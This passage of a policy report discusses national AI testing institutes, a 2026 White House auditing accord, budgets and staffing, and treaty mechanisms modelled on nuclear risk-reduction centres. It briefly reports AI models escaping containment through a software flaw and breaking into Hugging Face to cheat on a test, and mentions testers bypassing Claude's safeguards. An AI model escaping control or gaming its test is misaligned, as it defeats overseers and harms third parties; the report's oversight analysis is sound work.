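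A treaty needs a stronger rule than a fine, because a company close to a valuable breakthrough might choose to pay it. Each Party could promise to keep a model off the market, or stop a training run, until the testers have the access they asked for. A court could hear the company's objections in the meantime. The rule would also mean that the institute doesn't have to prove a model is dangerous without being allowed to examine it.

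### The White House accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes four voluntary steps, including "robust internal controls", an "independent external auditor" to assess whether they work, and a board committee at each company to evaluate the auditors' reports. The text adds that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball).

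The accord originally had no dates. The administration's task force and the six companies agreed on some when they met on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls |
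| End of January 2027 | Bring in minimum standards for those controls, and try to have independent board members review how well it is keeping the accord |

The order of these dates is odd. The auditor arrives a month before the company must have standards to audit against, and the board committee may meet on the day the standards are due. Its first review could confirm that the standards exist, but hardly that they work. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House statement, which describes controls meant to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That covers escapes like the one in July, but an auditor could do everything the statement describes without testing whether a model can help build a weapon.

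The accord could still do some good, because an auditor inside the company may see more than a government tester with an API account, and a board that receives a bad report in writing will find it harder to claim ignorance later. But the company chooses and pays the auditor and sends the report to its own directors. None of the published commitments includes sharing the report with the government's testing centre.

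The EU's regulation sets a stricter standard. Before the Commission appoints an outside expert, it has to consider any shared ownership, management or staff with the developer, and any contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. An auditor that one of the six companies hires in December would have to explain that contract before working for the Commission in 2027. Demand for auditors could therefore shrink the small pool of specialists available to governments. A treaty should let private audits add to a national body's own tests but never replace them.

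### What the institutes have to spend

| Institute | Resources |
|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million for 2025–26; more than 100 technical staff in 2025 |
| US centre (CAISSI) | $10 million a year in mid-2025 |
| EU AI Office | 36 people in the unit that evaluates frontier models, July 2026 |
| Japan's institute | About 30 people in late 2025; the government wants about 200 |
| India's institute | A share of ₹20.46 crore (about $2.5 million), the 2024 five-year budget for all "safe and trusted AI" work in the national AI programme |
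| Canada's institute | C$50 million over five years, announced in 2024 |

These figures are not strictly comparable, because some cover a whole institute and others only one unit, and India's institute is a network of universities and other bodies with their own funds. Most also predate the autumn of 2026, when several governments became much more worried about AI.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo written when the American centre was still called CAISI, puts the centre's budget at roughly a tenth of its British counterpart's. The memo's numbers don't quite establish this, because they compare the American $10 million a year with Britain's initial £100 million (about $125 million), which was start-up money and not an annual budget. The British budget for 2025–26 is a fairer comparison. It was £66 million, or about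 $89 million at the mid-2025 exchange rate, so the American centre had about 11 percent as much and the memo's estimate is about right. But the estimate exaggerates the gap between the two governments, because American intelligence agencies and national laboratories test models on their own budgets.

Developers spend far more. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, or about $37 million a day. At that rate, the American centre's annual budget would have lasted about six and a half hours, and the British institute's less than two and a half days.

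An institute doesn't need to match this, because testing a model takes far less computing than training one. The Federation of American Scientists' memo cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough for a government test cluster, at a time when xAI's Colossus had 200,000. Britain's institute shares Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips, with other researchers. Tests in which a model works as an agent for hours or days use much more computing than a list of questions, so the lower end of the estimate is probably already too small. Even 128 chips would be well above the 16 at which Scher and colleagues would require a declaration, so the institute would have to register its own machines.

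The memo proposes a larger American centre with 80 to 150 technical staff. Setting it up would cost $155–275 million. Running it would cost $67–155 million a year, about 7 to 15 times the centre's budget in mid-2025. Congress would authorise it for five years, and the government's auditors would review it after three.

A government can estimate its own needs from the number of models it expects to test:

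*testers needed = models a year × person-weeks per model ÷ working weeks in a year*

If the body expects 20 models a year, each needing 60 person-weeks of testing, and its staff work 44 weeks a year, it needs about 27 testers. But models don't arrive evenly. If testers get only four weeks with each model, one model occupies 15 people, and three released in the same month would need 45. That is more than the EU's whole evaluation unit, which was reported to have 36 people just before the EU's enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A longer access period can therefore help as much as a bigger budget, at no cost to the government.

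### Pay, recruitment and clearance

People who can test a frontier model can usually also get a job building one. In 2025 the British institute advertised research posts at up to about £145,000. The main American federal pay scale stopped at $195,200, and the separate scales for senior scientists and specialists went up to $225,700. Frontier developers often advertised basic salaries above $300,000, plus shares.

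Governments can still recruit good people if the work is interesting enough. The British institute's early staff included Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung from OpenAI. The institute offered them the chance to test several companies' models and brief ministers on the results, which no single company can offer. An institute that loses its access to models will probably lose staff like these soon afterwards, whatever it pays.

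Hiring speed matters as well as salary. The Federation of American Scientists' memo recommends retention bonuses and "direct hire" powers, which let an agency skip much of the normal competition. The June executive order expands a federal hiring programme, but for cybersecurity specialists, and the order's provisions depend on money Congress has already approved. A treaty can't set national pay scales, but it could require each Party to exempt its testing body from any civil service pay cap that leaves key posts empty for more than, say, six months.

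Security clearance further reduces the number of people an institute can hire. The United States normally clears only its own citizens, and Britain usually expects five years' residence for its standard check and ten for the highest level. Many of the best AI researchers have moved countries recently and would fail these conditions. An institute that requires top clearance for every post would exclude them even from work that involves no secrets, such as designing better tests. It should decide for each post what clearance is needed. It should also begin the checks when it makes a job offer, because a tester who waits nine months for clearance may miss two generations of models.

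### Secure computing, trade secrets and classified findings

An institute that copies a model's weights onto its own computers becomes a target for intelligence services that want them. The Federation of American Scientists' memo recommends a core facility with no connection to outside networks, built to a standard called Security Level 5, which is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. According to the memo, no existing data centre or AI company met that standard. It warns that hosting models' weights at a centre without such a facility would carry an unacceptable risk of theft.

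The facility also has to contain the model. The OpenAI models that escaped in July found a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the test they were taking. A government laboratory that removes a model's safeguards to test it would be running a more dangerous version than the public one, so it first needs an outside team to try to break its containment.

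While a secure facility is being built, testers can work on the developer's premises. This keeps the model's weights where they are, which companies prefer, and limits the damage if the government's security is poor. But the institute may not want to bring a test of whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon, because the test contains secrets that the company's computers may not be cleared to hold. Such tests need a government site with the right clearance, like the one where American nuclear laboratories test Anthropic's models.

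Companies reasonably worry that testers will leak trade secrets, because a training method can be worth billions. The EU's regulation requires outside experts to keep what they learn confidential and maintain proper computer security, and the Commission can dismiss them if they don't. The regulation also discourages companies from marking everything secret. In formal proceedings, the Commission can require a company to justify each claim of confidentiality, document by document, and to supply a version with the secrets removed. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. A treaty could use this rule almost word for word.

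When a finding is classified, the people who need to fix the flaw may not be allowed to read about it. The American order lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but an engineer without clearance might learn only that the model failed. An institute can reduce this problem by writing each finding in three versions from the start: a full version for cleared officials, one for the company with enough detail to fix the flaw, and a short public version that gives the result without the method. Foreign governments may need a separate version.

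### How a small state could share an institute

Few small countries can afford even the cheapest version of the American proposal, which costs $67 million a year. Ten of them could share it for an average of $6.7 million each, with larger economies paying more. They could also start with a cheaper regional institute that tests only public models and those with published weights. It wouldn't need the most secure kind of facility, and it could still tell its members which models are safe enough for their hospitals and power grids.

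Countries already share inspectors in other fields. The Pacific Aviation Safety Office, based in Vanuatu, supplies inspectors to island states too small to employ enough of their own, while each government keeps the legal power over its airlines. Argentina and Brazil have shared a nuclear inspectorate since 1991, in which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. That suits neighbours who don't fully trust each other, and it would be a reasonable model for two countries with large data centres near a common border.

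A member state that relies on a regional institute still needs its own contact official and a domestic authority with the power to order a local data centre to switch off a model. Its law also has to give the institute's staff the same rights to records and premises that national inspectors would have. The host country is the most likely source of trouble, because it could pressure an institute on its own territory. The founding agreement should therefore require the institute to send each finding to all members on the same day, and should prevent any single government from appointing the director.

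Small states that share a regional institute would also gain bargaining power, because a frontier developer can more easily ignore a request for early access from a country of three million people than from a regional market of a hundred million. But these states would have to compromise on the institute's priorities, and a member with an unusual problem, such as a large offshore banking sector, might wait a long time for the tests it wants.

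### Signs that a body exists only on paper

Governments can announce an institute in a day, so its existence proves little. Several signs suggest that it isn't doing the job:

- It tests models only after the public can already use them, or always through the same API as any customer.
- It has never published a finding, even in summary, and no developer has ever changed a model or delayed a release because of one.
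- It learns about incidents from the news. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (EU AI regulation enters the phase of "substantive enforcement"), Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had heard about the Hugging Face hack from a company's blog post.
- Its senior technical posts stay vacant, or people on short loans from other agencies fill them.
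- Its budget exists in a speech or a strategy but not in the accounts.
- Nobody has told other governments whom to contact. By March 2026, seven months after the legal deadline, only 8 of the EU's 27 member states had notified the Commission of their single contact points for the AI Act, as 高 also reported.

Some of these signs can mislead. A young institute will have vacancies, and one that works mainly on nuclear or biological risks may have good reasons to publish almost nothing. But even an institute that keeps most of its work secret can publish how many models it tested before release, how many days it had with each, and how many of its posts are empty.

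## Connecting national bodies across borders

A national institute that tests every model built in its own country may still know nothing about a dangerous one built abroad. An agreement can help by linking national bodies in three ways. An *incident channel* carries warnings about dangerous AI events between governments. In a *standing joint commission*, a few officials from each side meet regularly to settle questions about compliance. Shared technical work lets testers compare their methods and sometimes examine the same model. The United States and the Soviet Union ran both a warning channel and a joint commission for years, and the records of both give fairly clear evidence of what such links can do.

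### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

In 1983 a working group led by the American senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed centres that would keep a 24-hour watch for events that might lead to a nuclear incident. That September a Soviet warning system mistakenly reported five American missiles, and a single colonel decided not to pass on the alarm. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes how such close calls made the American and Soviet governments more willing to negotiate.

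The centres that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on in September 1987 were more modest than the senators had wanted. The Soviet delegation insisted on keeping to nuclear matters, and according to an official commentary published with the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987), the centres were not meant to manage crises. Their main job was to exchange the notices that other treaties required. Each government had to open a centre in its capital, staff it as it saw fit, and send representatives to a joint meeting at least once a year. The centres opened on 1 April 1988. The American one was in the State Department and the Soviet one in the defence ministry, so the centres did not have to be in equivalent ministries.

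At first the centres handled only the notices of ballistic missile launches that two agreements from the early 1970s required. A 1988 agreement required at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of a long-range or submarine-launched ballistic missile, with the planned date, launch area and impact area, according to the Aerospace Corporation's *Arms Control and Disarmament Agreements* (2021). Another agreement, published by the US Department of Defense, required 14 days' notice of one major exercise with heavy bombers each year. Either side could also send any other message as a sign of good will.

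The two governments agreed on the format of each notice in advance, so a duty officer could send one without asking a minister. In 2023 the American staff worked around the clock, translating incoming messages immediately and passing them to the relevant agencies. Staff at the two centres also tested the line every two hours.

The technical rules in the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol I to the Agreement* (1987) covered authentication. Each side used terminals of the same make and model, and a device scrambled every message with random data from a floppy disk. The governments exchanged the keys through their embassies, so a forger would have needed the right disk as well as access to the line. Each centre wrote in its own language and left translation to the receiver, and a printer recorded what the operators told each other.

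The American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with the Soviet Union in its first year. Over the life of the New START treaty, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notices. The channel was also easy to extend, and in 2013 it began carrying cyber notices between the two countries.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov compare two emergencies. On 11 September 2001, the United States put its forces on high alert while the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down, so the deputy secretary of state used the centre to tell Moscow that the alert was "not directed at Russia". In 1995, Norway had told the Russian foreign ministry about a research rocket, but the notice never reached the officers who watched for missiles. President Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the cases used to order a nuclear strike.

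This is better evidence that a routine channel can survive a political breakdown than that the centres prevented a war. Both sides kept using the centres for missile launch notices after Russia suspended New START. Gottemoeller and Zhukov accept that the evidence for preventing a war is weak, and Gottemoeller is a sympathetic judge because she negotiated New START for the United States. The centres could do little about Russia's nuclear threats, which were deliberate and not the result of misunderstandings.

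### What an AI incident channel needs

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up an incident channel, but left the working details for later. Most of those details could be modelled on the nuclear centres.

Duty officers should answer messages from other countries, and they need a tested way to reach the AI safety institute and the officials who can order a company to stop. The Norwegian rocket notice reached a ministry but not the people who needed it. A treaty should therefore require each Party to show that messages reach the institute and these officials, for example in an unannounced drill twice a year.

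The office has to be open all night, since 9 a.m. in Washington is 9 or 10 p.m. in Beijing. It could be an existing office. The American risk reduction centre already has the staff, translators and experience with cyber notices, so it could take on AI at little cost.

Governments also need to settle in advance which events to report. The Soviet and American notices covered planned actions as well as accidents, and an AI list could do the same:

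| Event | When to notify |
|---|---|
| An AI system is acting outside its developer's control on computers in another country | Within 1 hour of the government learning of it |
| Someone has stolen a frontier model's weights | Within 24 hours |
| A government will hold a cyber exercise with AI that others could mistake for an attack | At least 24 hours before |
| A developer will start a training run above an agreed threshold | At least 14 days before |

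These deadlines are only a starting point for negotiators. Their effect depends on domestic law, because a government can't pass on what its companies haven't reported. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gave developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents. If a company used all 15 days, a one-hour deadline for the government would make little difference.

In the first message, the sender should briefly state what happened and when, which systems and countries it affects, whether it is still going on, how sure the sender is, and whom to call. Lawyers will want to wait for a full investigation, so the treaty should provide that a warning is not an admission of fault.

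Authentication has become harder since 1987 because AI can imitate an official's voice and face, so a video call from a familiar minister is weak evidence of who is calling. Keys that diplomats deliver by hand are still a good defence, and so is a rule that the receiver calls back on a separate line before taking any drastic step. Harmless precautions, such as warning hospitals to check their networks, should not wait for the callback.

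A government may still refuse to answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Gottemoeller and Zhukov note that Beijing isn't used to exchanging routine messages without constant oversight by senior leaders, although it already exchanges missile launch notices with Russia. Starting with routine, scheduled notices would give Chinese and American duty officers some practice before a serious incident.

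### The Standing Consultative Commission

A warning channel is poorly suited to handling disputes about whether a country has broken the agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union used the Standing Consultative Commission for such disputes, having set it up in December 1972 to oversee their first treaties limiting nuclear missiles and missile defences. The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Standing Consultative Commission* (Federation of American Scientists, 1972) gave each side a commissioner, a deputy and whatever staff it needed. The commission had to meet at least twice a year, and either commissioner could call an extra session.

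The Commission's mandate covered questions about compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". A government could therefore ask about unclear activity without accusing anyone. The commissioners also worked out procedures for destroying surplus weapons and could consider amendments to the treaties.

The Commission's proceedings were private unless both commissioners agreed otherwise, though the administration briefed congressional committees on what the Commission had agreed. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner in 1979, told senators that this privacy made the talks more candid, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). Buchheim's predecessor, Sidney Graybeal, said the American negotiators had made clear that the privacy rule gave neither commissioner a veto over what the US government chose to publish. The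 Soviet Union nevertheless objected when Washington released a paper on compliance in 1978.

The State Department's account, printed with the hearing, describes how several of the questions ended:

| Question | Outcome |
|---|---|
| In 1973 the United States saw extra Soviet silos that might have been for banned missiles | The Soviet side said they were launch-control posts; the United States came to agree and closed the matter in 1977 |
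| In 1976 the Soviet Union was late in dismantling 41 old launchers | It admitted this before the United States raised it, finished by the agreed date, and held back new submarines until then |
| The Soviet side said that American shelters over missile silos blocked its satellites' view | The United States cut their size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979 |
| The new Soviet SS-19 missile seemed too large to count as "light" | The Commission could not settle it, because the treaty had never defined a "heavy" missile |

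Both sides made concessions, and the United States changed its practice even though it believed it was complying. But the SS-19 question was not settled until the next treaty, which set a dividing line by weight. An AI commission would have the same problem if negotiators left "frontier model" or "training run" undefined in the hope that officials would define them later.

The Commission's biggest failure was over a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty allowed large early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards, and this one was hundreds of miles inland. By August 1988 the United States had been pressing for its removal for more than five years, in the Commission and elsewhere, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *United States Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988). The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that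 the Commission had no power to impose sanctions. But Washington could refuse to conclude new arms agreements while the radar stood.

The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation in October 1989. He implied that the military had misled the country's civilian leaders about the radar's purpose (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation*, 1989). Soviet diplomats may therefore have spent years repeating a false explanation that they believed.

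American politics also weakened the Commission. Everard argues in *Arms Control Discourse* that the Reagan administration heavily downplayed its role between 1981 and 1985, and that public accusations of cheating made it harder for the Commission to resolve anything. The Commission still did some work, and in 1985 the two sides reached an understanding about running air defence equipment during tests of anti-missile interceptors. According to the Federation of American Scientists (1985), a Party had up to thirty days to explain any overlap.

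### Adapting the commission to AI

An AI commission could copy much of this, including the right to call an extra session and the freedom to raise "ambiguous" situations. Two sessions a year would be too few, because a developer can train and release a model between them. A session every two months, plus urgent sessions within 72 hours of a request, would be more realistic.

The commissioners would also have less evidence. American satellites could photograph a silo, and the Commission then discussed what the photograph meant. A picture of a data centre doesn't show what its chips are doing, so each commissioner would need the legal right to obtain records from companies and the armed forces. Otherwise, an AI commissioner could in good faith defend a violation like the Krasnoyarsk radar. When the Soviet side questioned whether the United States had properly dismantled a missile-defence site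 in Montana, American officials showed it photographs from before and after. Data-centre logs could provide similar evidence if outsiders could check that nobody had altered them.

Confidentiality should have a time limit. If a serious question is still open after, say, 90 days, either government should be free to publish its own account. Publishing might make the two governments less willing to compromise, but permanent secrecy lets a violator delay for years without consequences.

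This arrangement suits two countries better than twenty. If every Party had a separate commission with every other:

*number of commissions = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2*

If each pair of Parties has its own commission, two Parties need one, ten need 45 and thirty need 435. Governments have responded to the same arithmetic when arranging inspections. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) studied 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Two-party treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time, while treaties with many parties used an international institution's inspectors 47 percent. The paper adds that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. A treaty with many members should therefore have one shared commission with a permanent secretariat. The United States and China could keep a separate commission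 for matters they would not discuss in front of the others.

### The network of AI safety institutes

Testers in different countries have already worked together under much looser arrangements. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes grew out of a statement governments adopted in Seoul in May 2024, and first met in San Francisco that November. Its founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

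The network has no treaty behind it and cannot require a member to do anything. Its most useful product has been a series of joint exercises:

| Exercise | What the members tested |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on general knowledge, made-up answers and use of several languages |
| Published June 2025 | Two models with public weights, on whether their safeguards held in ten languages |
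| Published July 2025 | AI agents, on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity |

The exercises showed how much small choices affect a result. For example, the number of attempts a tester allows an agent can change its score, and an automated grader that works well in English may misjudge answers in another language. Two honest institutes could therefore reach different verdicts on the same model.

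In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The members dropped "safety" from the name, as the British and American institutes had already done. Measurement is a narrower purpose, but governments with very different views on regulation can all accept it.

In April 2024, Britain and the United States signed a memorandum on joint testing. Later that year, their AI safety institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Each institute ran its own tests, and they compared results. Both found that they could usually get round Claude's safeguards with known tricks. o1 solved 45 percent of a set of 40 public hacking challenges, while the best earlier model in the comparison solved 35 percent.

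The models in these tests are long out of date, and the politics have changed. The two institutes kept cooperating for a while after the American president changed. In 2025 both looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and the American testers found two previously unknown flaws that an attacker could combine to take over a user's session. Since the White House's request of September 2026, the British institute has still tested GPT-6.2 Astra, but its access now depends on another government's timetable as well as on the companies.

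### Mutual recognition and secret models

Under *mutual recognition*, one country accepts another's test results as its own. Companies don't have to repeat the same test in every market, and small countries can use results from tests they couldn't run themselves. The United States and the European Union do this for inspections of medicine factories. The American regulator assessed each EU country's inspectors separately. It began accepting results from eight countries in November 2017 and added the others in stages until July 2019.

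AI institutes would first have to show that they get similar results from the same model. Chance alone can produce a large difference. If two institutes each give a model *n* tasks of their own, and it solves a share *p* of them, their scores can differ by luck by up to roughly:

*2 × √(2p(1 − p) ÷ n)*

If two national bodies each test a model on 40 tasks and it solves about 40 percent of them, their scores must differ by about 22 percentage points to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. With 200 tasks each, the threshold falls to just under 10 points. An agreement that lets a Party reject foreign results when they "differ significantly" should therefore also set a minimum number of tasks.

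Secrecy is a harder problem than statistics. Tests of a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons can contain secrets that American law lets officials share with very few foreign governments. Developers fear that each extra copy of a model's weights makes theft more likely. Governments may also want to be the first to know what a new model can do. Each institute may therefore get deep access only to models built in its own country, and other countries would have to rely on an institute whose government has an interest in the developer's success.

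AI institutes could recognise one another's tests of ordinary reliability while keeping weapons tests national. Computer security has a precedent for this kind of partial recognition. Under an arrangement called Common Criteria, about thirty countries accept one another's certificates for secure products, but mostly for the lower levels of scrutiny, and they can make exceptions for national security.

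For the secret part, the foreign institute can write the test questions and have the home institute run them while a foreign observer watches. The weights stay in place, but the home institute sees the questions, so the foreign institute would need new ones each time. An easier check is for both institutes to test a model with public weights every few months. If the home institute regularly misses dangers that others find in that model, they have good reason to doubt its secret results too.

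### When one side has no single institute

Joint work is harder when the partners are structured differently. The American centre can speak for itself on testing methods, but in China several institutions test models, while others hold the legal power or conduct the diplomacy. If the United States picks a partner by name, it may choose one that understands the subject but can't commit the government.

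Excellent technical partners exist. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) points to the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the laboratory's results resembled his company's. But unlike the British institute, the laboratory also develops models, so an American tester who described a new method to its staff would be sharing it with a developer as well as an evaluator.

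A treaty can connect governments that are organised differently by matching functions instead of institutions. Each Party would name one office to receive all messages and list who handles incidents, testing and enforcement. China could name three bodies for these functions and the United States two. The office that receives messages would have to forward them within a fixed time, and its written replies would bind the whole government. The Soviet and American centres could work together, although a diplomatic body hosted one and a military body hosted the other, because both centres had the same duties.

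If Beijing doesn't want to choose a lead body yet, unofficial meetings can keep the technical work going. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) recommends bringing more scientists and engineers into meetings where officials attend informally or not at all, with help from the American national laboratories. Such meetings can identify a shared problem, but the participants can't commit their governments to answer when the other side calls.

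### What rivals can safely share

Singer suggests that American and Chinese officials compare how they organise *red teams*, groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. He would not let them describe the prompts they use to extract sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology that could increase the danger. He also rejects any trade of advanced chips for safety promises. Those limits, extended to cover allies and incidents, might look like this:

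| Material | Between allies | Between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of an incident | Yes | Yes |
| How to organise and score a test | Yes | Yes |
| Summary results for released models | Yes | Yes |
| Questions from weapons tests | Only with cleared staff | No |
| Working methods for getting round safeguards | Yes, once the developer knows | Only after the developer has fixed the flaw |
| Weights of unreleased models | Only with the developer's consent | No |

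Incident warnings are the hardest to keep within these limits. If a model is breaking into hospital computer systems, the receiving government needs enough detail to stop it, but that detail may also show how to repeat the attack. Security teams often handle this by sharing signs of the attack, such as the network addresses it comes from, and withholding the method. A government could do the same at first and reveal more only if the defence fails.

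Critics object that safety and capability are too closely related for any such line to separate them. Training on human feedback is a good example. Researchers developed it partly to make models follow people's intentions, and it then helped turn language models into successful commercial products. A good test can also show a rival's developers what their model can't yet do. The critics fear that the country with the weaker models will gain more from each meeting.

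Some former American officials reply that the United States learns from the talks too. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing, as saying that dialogue gives "visibility into where China is going". She added that without it Americans could not understand Chinese vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them. This argument may persuade people in Washington, but it would also give Chinese officials a reason to send delegates who know very little.

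A country can be harmed by a rival's carelessness. A stolen or badly contained Chinese model could attack American banks, so the United States gains if Chinese developers learn to contain their models. American officials reasoned similarly about nuclear weapons. In 1962 they spoke publicly about coded locks that prevent unauthorised use, partly hoping the Soviet Union would adopt them, but kept the designs secret. When Chinese experts asked for help with such locks in the 1990s, Washington decided that the details would reveal too much.

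Officials should apply the same test to AI exchanges by asking whether the information would mainly help a rival control its models or improve them. Developers should help judge this, as Singer recommends, because they know which methods are valuable. But they shouldn't have the final say, since a company can call almost anything a trade secret. A security-cleared panel could decide on most material before each meeting. Urgent warnings can't wait that long, so governments should approve in advance the format for incident reports and what they may contain.

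## A sample treaty article, and how to check that states comply

Governments usually appoint the body a treaty requires, though some take years. They are much slower to pass the laws the body needs, and some still have not passed any decades later. The best evidence comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which each Party must name a National Authority, and from a UN Security Council resolution meant to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists.

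### What governments did under two older texts

The chemical convention's inspection body, the OPCW, has counted National Authorities and laws since 1997. The table combines counts from its *Report on the Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII* (2005), *Report to the Conference of the States Parties at Its Fourteenth Session* (2009) and *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025).

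| Date | Parties | With a National Authority | With laws covering all the main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2003 | 154 | 126 (82%) | 51 (33%) |
| October 2005 | 174 | 147 (84%) | 59 (34%) |
| 2006 | 181 | 172 (95%) | 72 (40%) |
| August 2009 | 188 | 181 (96%) | 86 (46%) |
| July 2025 | 193 | 192 (99%) | 130 (67%) |

The OPCW has used new legal criteria since 2013, so the last figure for laws is only roughly comparable with the earlier ones. Under these criteria, the number of Parties with full laws rose from 107 in 2013 to 130 in 2025, or about two a year. Somalia is now the only Party without a National Authority, but 63 Parties lack at least some of the minimum laws, and 27 of those have reported none.

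A deadline seems to have helped Parties appoint National Authorities. In October 2003 the Parties agreed to finish their national measures by November 2005. A month before the deadline, 27 still had no National Authority, but by the 2006 count only nine lacked one. Passing laws was harder. Only eight more Parties completed theirs in those two years, although the OPCW's staff gave technical help to 107 countries, partly because elections and changes of government forced officials to redraft or resubmit bills.

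Changes to a treaty bring a similar delay. A revision to the convention's list of the most tightly controlled chemicals took effect in June 2020. Five years later, only 82 of the 193 Parties had confirmed that the revision applied in their own law. In some countries it applied automatically, which can happen when a law refers to the treaty's list instead of copying it. An AI law that copies a treaty's compute threshold would probably go out of date when the treaty's threshold changed.

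UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of April 2004 ordered every state to pass "appropriate, effective" laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. Arms Control Today's *Progress on UN WMD Measure Mixed* pointed out that the resolution defined neither word. The 1540 Committee is the UN body that monitors the resolution, and its *Guidelines for Reporting* gives 28 October 2004 as the deadline for first reports. Only 54 of the UN's 191 members met it. By April 2006, 129 had reported, and a further year of seminars and workshops brought in just seven more. The committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2025) counted 185, with eight states still yet to report after 21 years.

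The duty to pass laws was binding but the reports were voluntary, according to Arms Control Today. Naming a contact point for the resolution is also voluntary. By March 2026, 157 states had named one, or 81 percent of UN members, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The figure for the National Authority, which the chemical convention requires, is 99 percent. The convention also has a permanent organisation to remind governments, which may explain part of the difference, but the figures still support making the duty binding.

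Laws did spread under the resolution. The 1540 Committee (2011) reported that the number of countries with legal frameworks on producing nuclear materials had risen from 32 in 2006 to more than 120 in 2011. Some of these countries may only have reported laws they already had. An official who worked with the committee told Arms Control Today that many countries did not always apply their laws.

### What studies of treaties found about enforcement

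Steven Hoffman of York University in Canada led a ten-year project, published in 2022, that collected 224 statistical studies of whether treaties achieved their aims. Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, reports that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Among treaties in other fields, including security, those with enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions on a country or expulsion from the treaty's own bodies, seemed to do better. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency showed no link with better results.

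This finding is a problem for anyone drafting an article on national bodies, because peer review is a kind of oversight and a published report is a kind of transparency. The finding has limits. The studies looked at outcomes such as child labour, and a treaty might give a country a competent testing institute long before anyone could measure a change in AI accidents. States may also accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. Poirier and Hoffman call for better evidence on when particular mechanisms work. Still, a drafter who relies on publicity alone is ignoring the best evidence available, and adding a penalty takes only a few lines of text.

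Governments also have to be willing to use the penalty. The Security Council could have imposed sanctions on states that ignored Resolution 1540, but three years later nobody had raised the possibility. The World Trade Organization avoids this problem by adopting dispute rulings unless every member agrees to reject them. An AI treaty could likewise impose a penalty automatically unless the other Parties agree to waive it.

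According to Hoffman's own account, Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, studies of ratification found much smaller effects than studies of signing, and studies of entry into force found none. The easiest duties should therefore begin at signature, while leaders are still paying attention.

### The sample article

The article below is an illustration that no government has proposed. It assumes that the rest of the treaty defines "frontier model", limits training and creates a small secretariat. A sentence after each paragraph explains its purpose.

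> **Article X: National bodies**
>
> *1. Official.* Within 30 days of signing, and without waiting for ratification, each state shall name an official and a deputy whom other signatories can reach at any hour.

Most governments can name an official without passing a law, so there is no reason to wait.

> *2. Committee.* Each Party shall establish or designate an AI security committee within 90 days after this agreement takes effect for that Party. The committee's members shall cover intelligence, defence, foreign affairs and the economy. The institute's director may put findings on the committee's agenda.

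A list of functions lets each country choose its own ministries but shows other Parties when one is missing.

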